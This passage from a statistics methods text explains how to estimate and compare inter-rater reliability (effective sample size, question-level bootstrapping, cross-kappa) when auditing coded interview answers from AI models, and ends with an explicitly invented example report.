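Suppose an audit asks each of 41 questions in 25 interviews, as Anthropic's did, and codes one answer per interview, for a total of 1,025 answers. If the within-question correlation is 0.3, dividing that total by 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2 shows that the answers carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with the three a team would report if it treated all 1,025 answers as independent.

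Doubling the interviews per question to 50 would raise the effective number only from 125 to 131, while doubling the number of questions would raise it to 250. A team can also greatly reduce coding by taking a few answers from every question. Five answers to each of the 41 questions, 205 in all, have an effective number of 93.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a team should estimate it from its own data. It may also differ between statistics. For a rate, it measures how similar the codes are within a question, but for kappa it also matters whether the auditors' disagreements cluster by question, as they might if one question often produced ambiguous replies.

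Bootstrapping by question doesn't require choosing a correlation. For each resample, the team draws 41 questions with replacement, keeps all the coded answers to each, and recalculates kappa, including expected agreement. Han and Kim used a similar method, resampling whole conversations 10,000 times because each conversation had many verdicts.

This interval accounts for the fact that the audit could have used other questions. If the team wants to draw conclusions only about these 41 questions, it should keep them all and resample the interviews within each one.

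### Three ways to compare studies

The easiest method is to recalculate one coefficient from both studies' tables. This removes differences between formulas, but not between samples. It would change nothing for Audits X and Y, whose kappas would still be 0.45 and 0.80. Kowalska and colleagues warn against comparing kappas from studies with different prevalence or bias. Reweighting can partly correct for these differences, but only if the teams have published the necessary tables.

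The teams can learn more by coding the same answers. Each might contribute 100, and both could then code all 200 with their own codebooks. Any difference in kappa could no longer come from differences in the answers. If the teams then exchanged codebooks and coded a new set of answers, they could also begin to separate the effect of the definitions from that of the auditors.

Even on shared answers, two teams can each agree well internally and still disagree with each other. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, therefore propose a coefficient called cross-kappa, which compares only codes from different teams:

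cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between teams / expected disagreement between teams)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between one team's codes and the other's for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average over all pairs with one code from each team, whichever answers the codes belong to. With one auditor per team and unordered codes, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

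Suppose two teams code the same 100 answers for mentions of training. One uses the loose definition of the training code, which counts any mention, and the other uses the strict one. Coders within each team agree perfectly, so both teams could publish a kappa of 1 under the same code name. But the first team applies the code to 60 answers and the second to only 20 of those 60. The teams therefore disagree on 40% of answers. The disagreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.56 = 0.29.

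Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgements of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched the same videos and marked the emotions they saw.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa in first city | Kappa in second city | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
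| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well with others in their own city about contentment, but not at all with raters in the other city. An ordinary confidence interval for either city's kappa would not have shown this lack of agreement between the cities.

Cross-kappa can be low simply because raters disagree within each city, so the last column normalises it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two cities' kappas. For awe, the normalised value of 0.69 suggests that the two groups had fairly similar views on average, although individual raters agreed little with others in either city.

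Individual codes can be unreliable even when the normalised cross-kappa is high. For contemplation, the normalised value between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.90, but cross-kappa itself was only 0.07. The ordinary cross-kappa therefore matters more in an audit where one person codes most answers. To calculate both figures, each team needs at least two auditors to code the shared answers.

### An example report for one code

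This invented report is for an audit with 41 questions and 25 interviews per question. A public file would contain the prompts, codebook and individual codes.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Code | "Doubts its answer because of training": the model gives its training as a reason to distrust what it has just said. A mention of training alone does not count. |
| Model interviewed | Model M, version of 3 August 2026, temperature 1, interviewed on 10–14 August |
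| Interviewer | Model N, version of 20 July 2026, temperature 1, with no instruction to steer the answers |
| Unit | The model's first reply to the opening question, one per interview |
| Sample | 205 replies, five drawn at random from each question before coding, with no extra examples of the code |
| Auditors | Two people outside the developer, trained for three hours on 40 other replies |
| What they could see | The question and reply, but not the model's name or anyone else's codes |
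| Codes before discussion | Both yes 124, only A 14, only B 8, neither 54 |
| Missing codes | Five replies: both auditors chose "unclear" for one, only B for three (A coded two yes and one no), and only A for one (B coded it yes) |
| Each auditor's rate | A 69%, B 66% |
| Agreement | Observed 89%, positive 0.92, negative 0.83 |
| Coefficient | Cohen's kappa, unweighted: 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.88 (5,000 resamples of the 41 questions) |
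| If "unclear" counts as a third code | Kappa 0.72 |
| Settling disagreements | A third person decided 22 replies and coded 11 of them yes |
| Published rate | 67.5%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 77% (questions resampled) |
| Repeated coding | None |

A reader can use the four counts to calculate AC1 (0.80) or PABAK (0.78), whichever their own audit used. But if their codebook counts any mention of training, the first row shows that the two audits coded different things. The teams would then need to code some of the same replies before comparing their rates.
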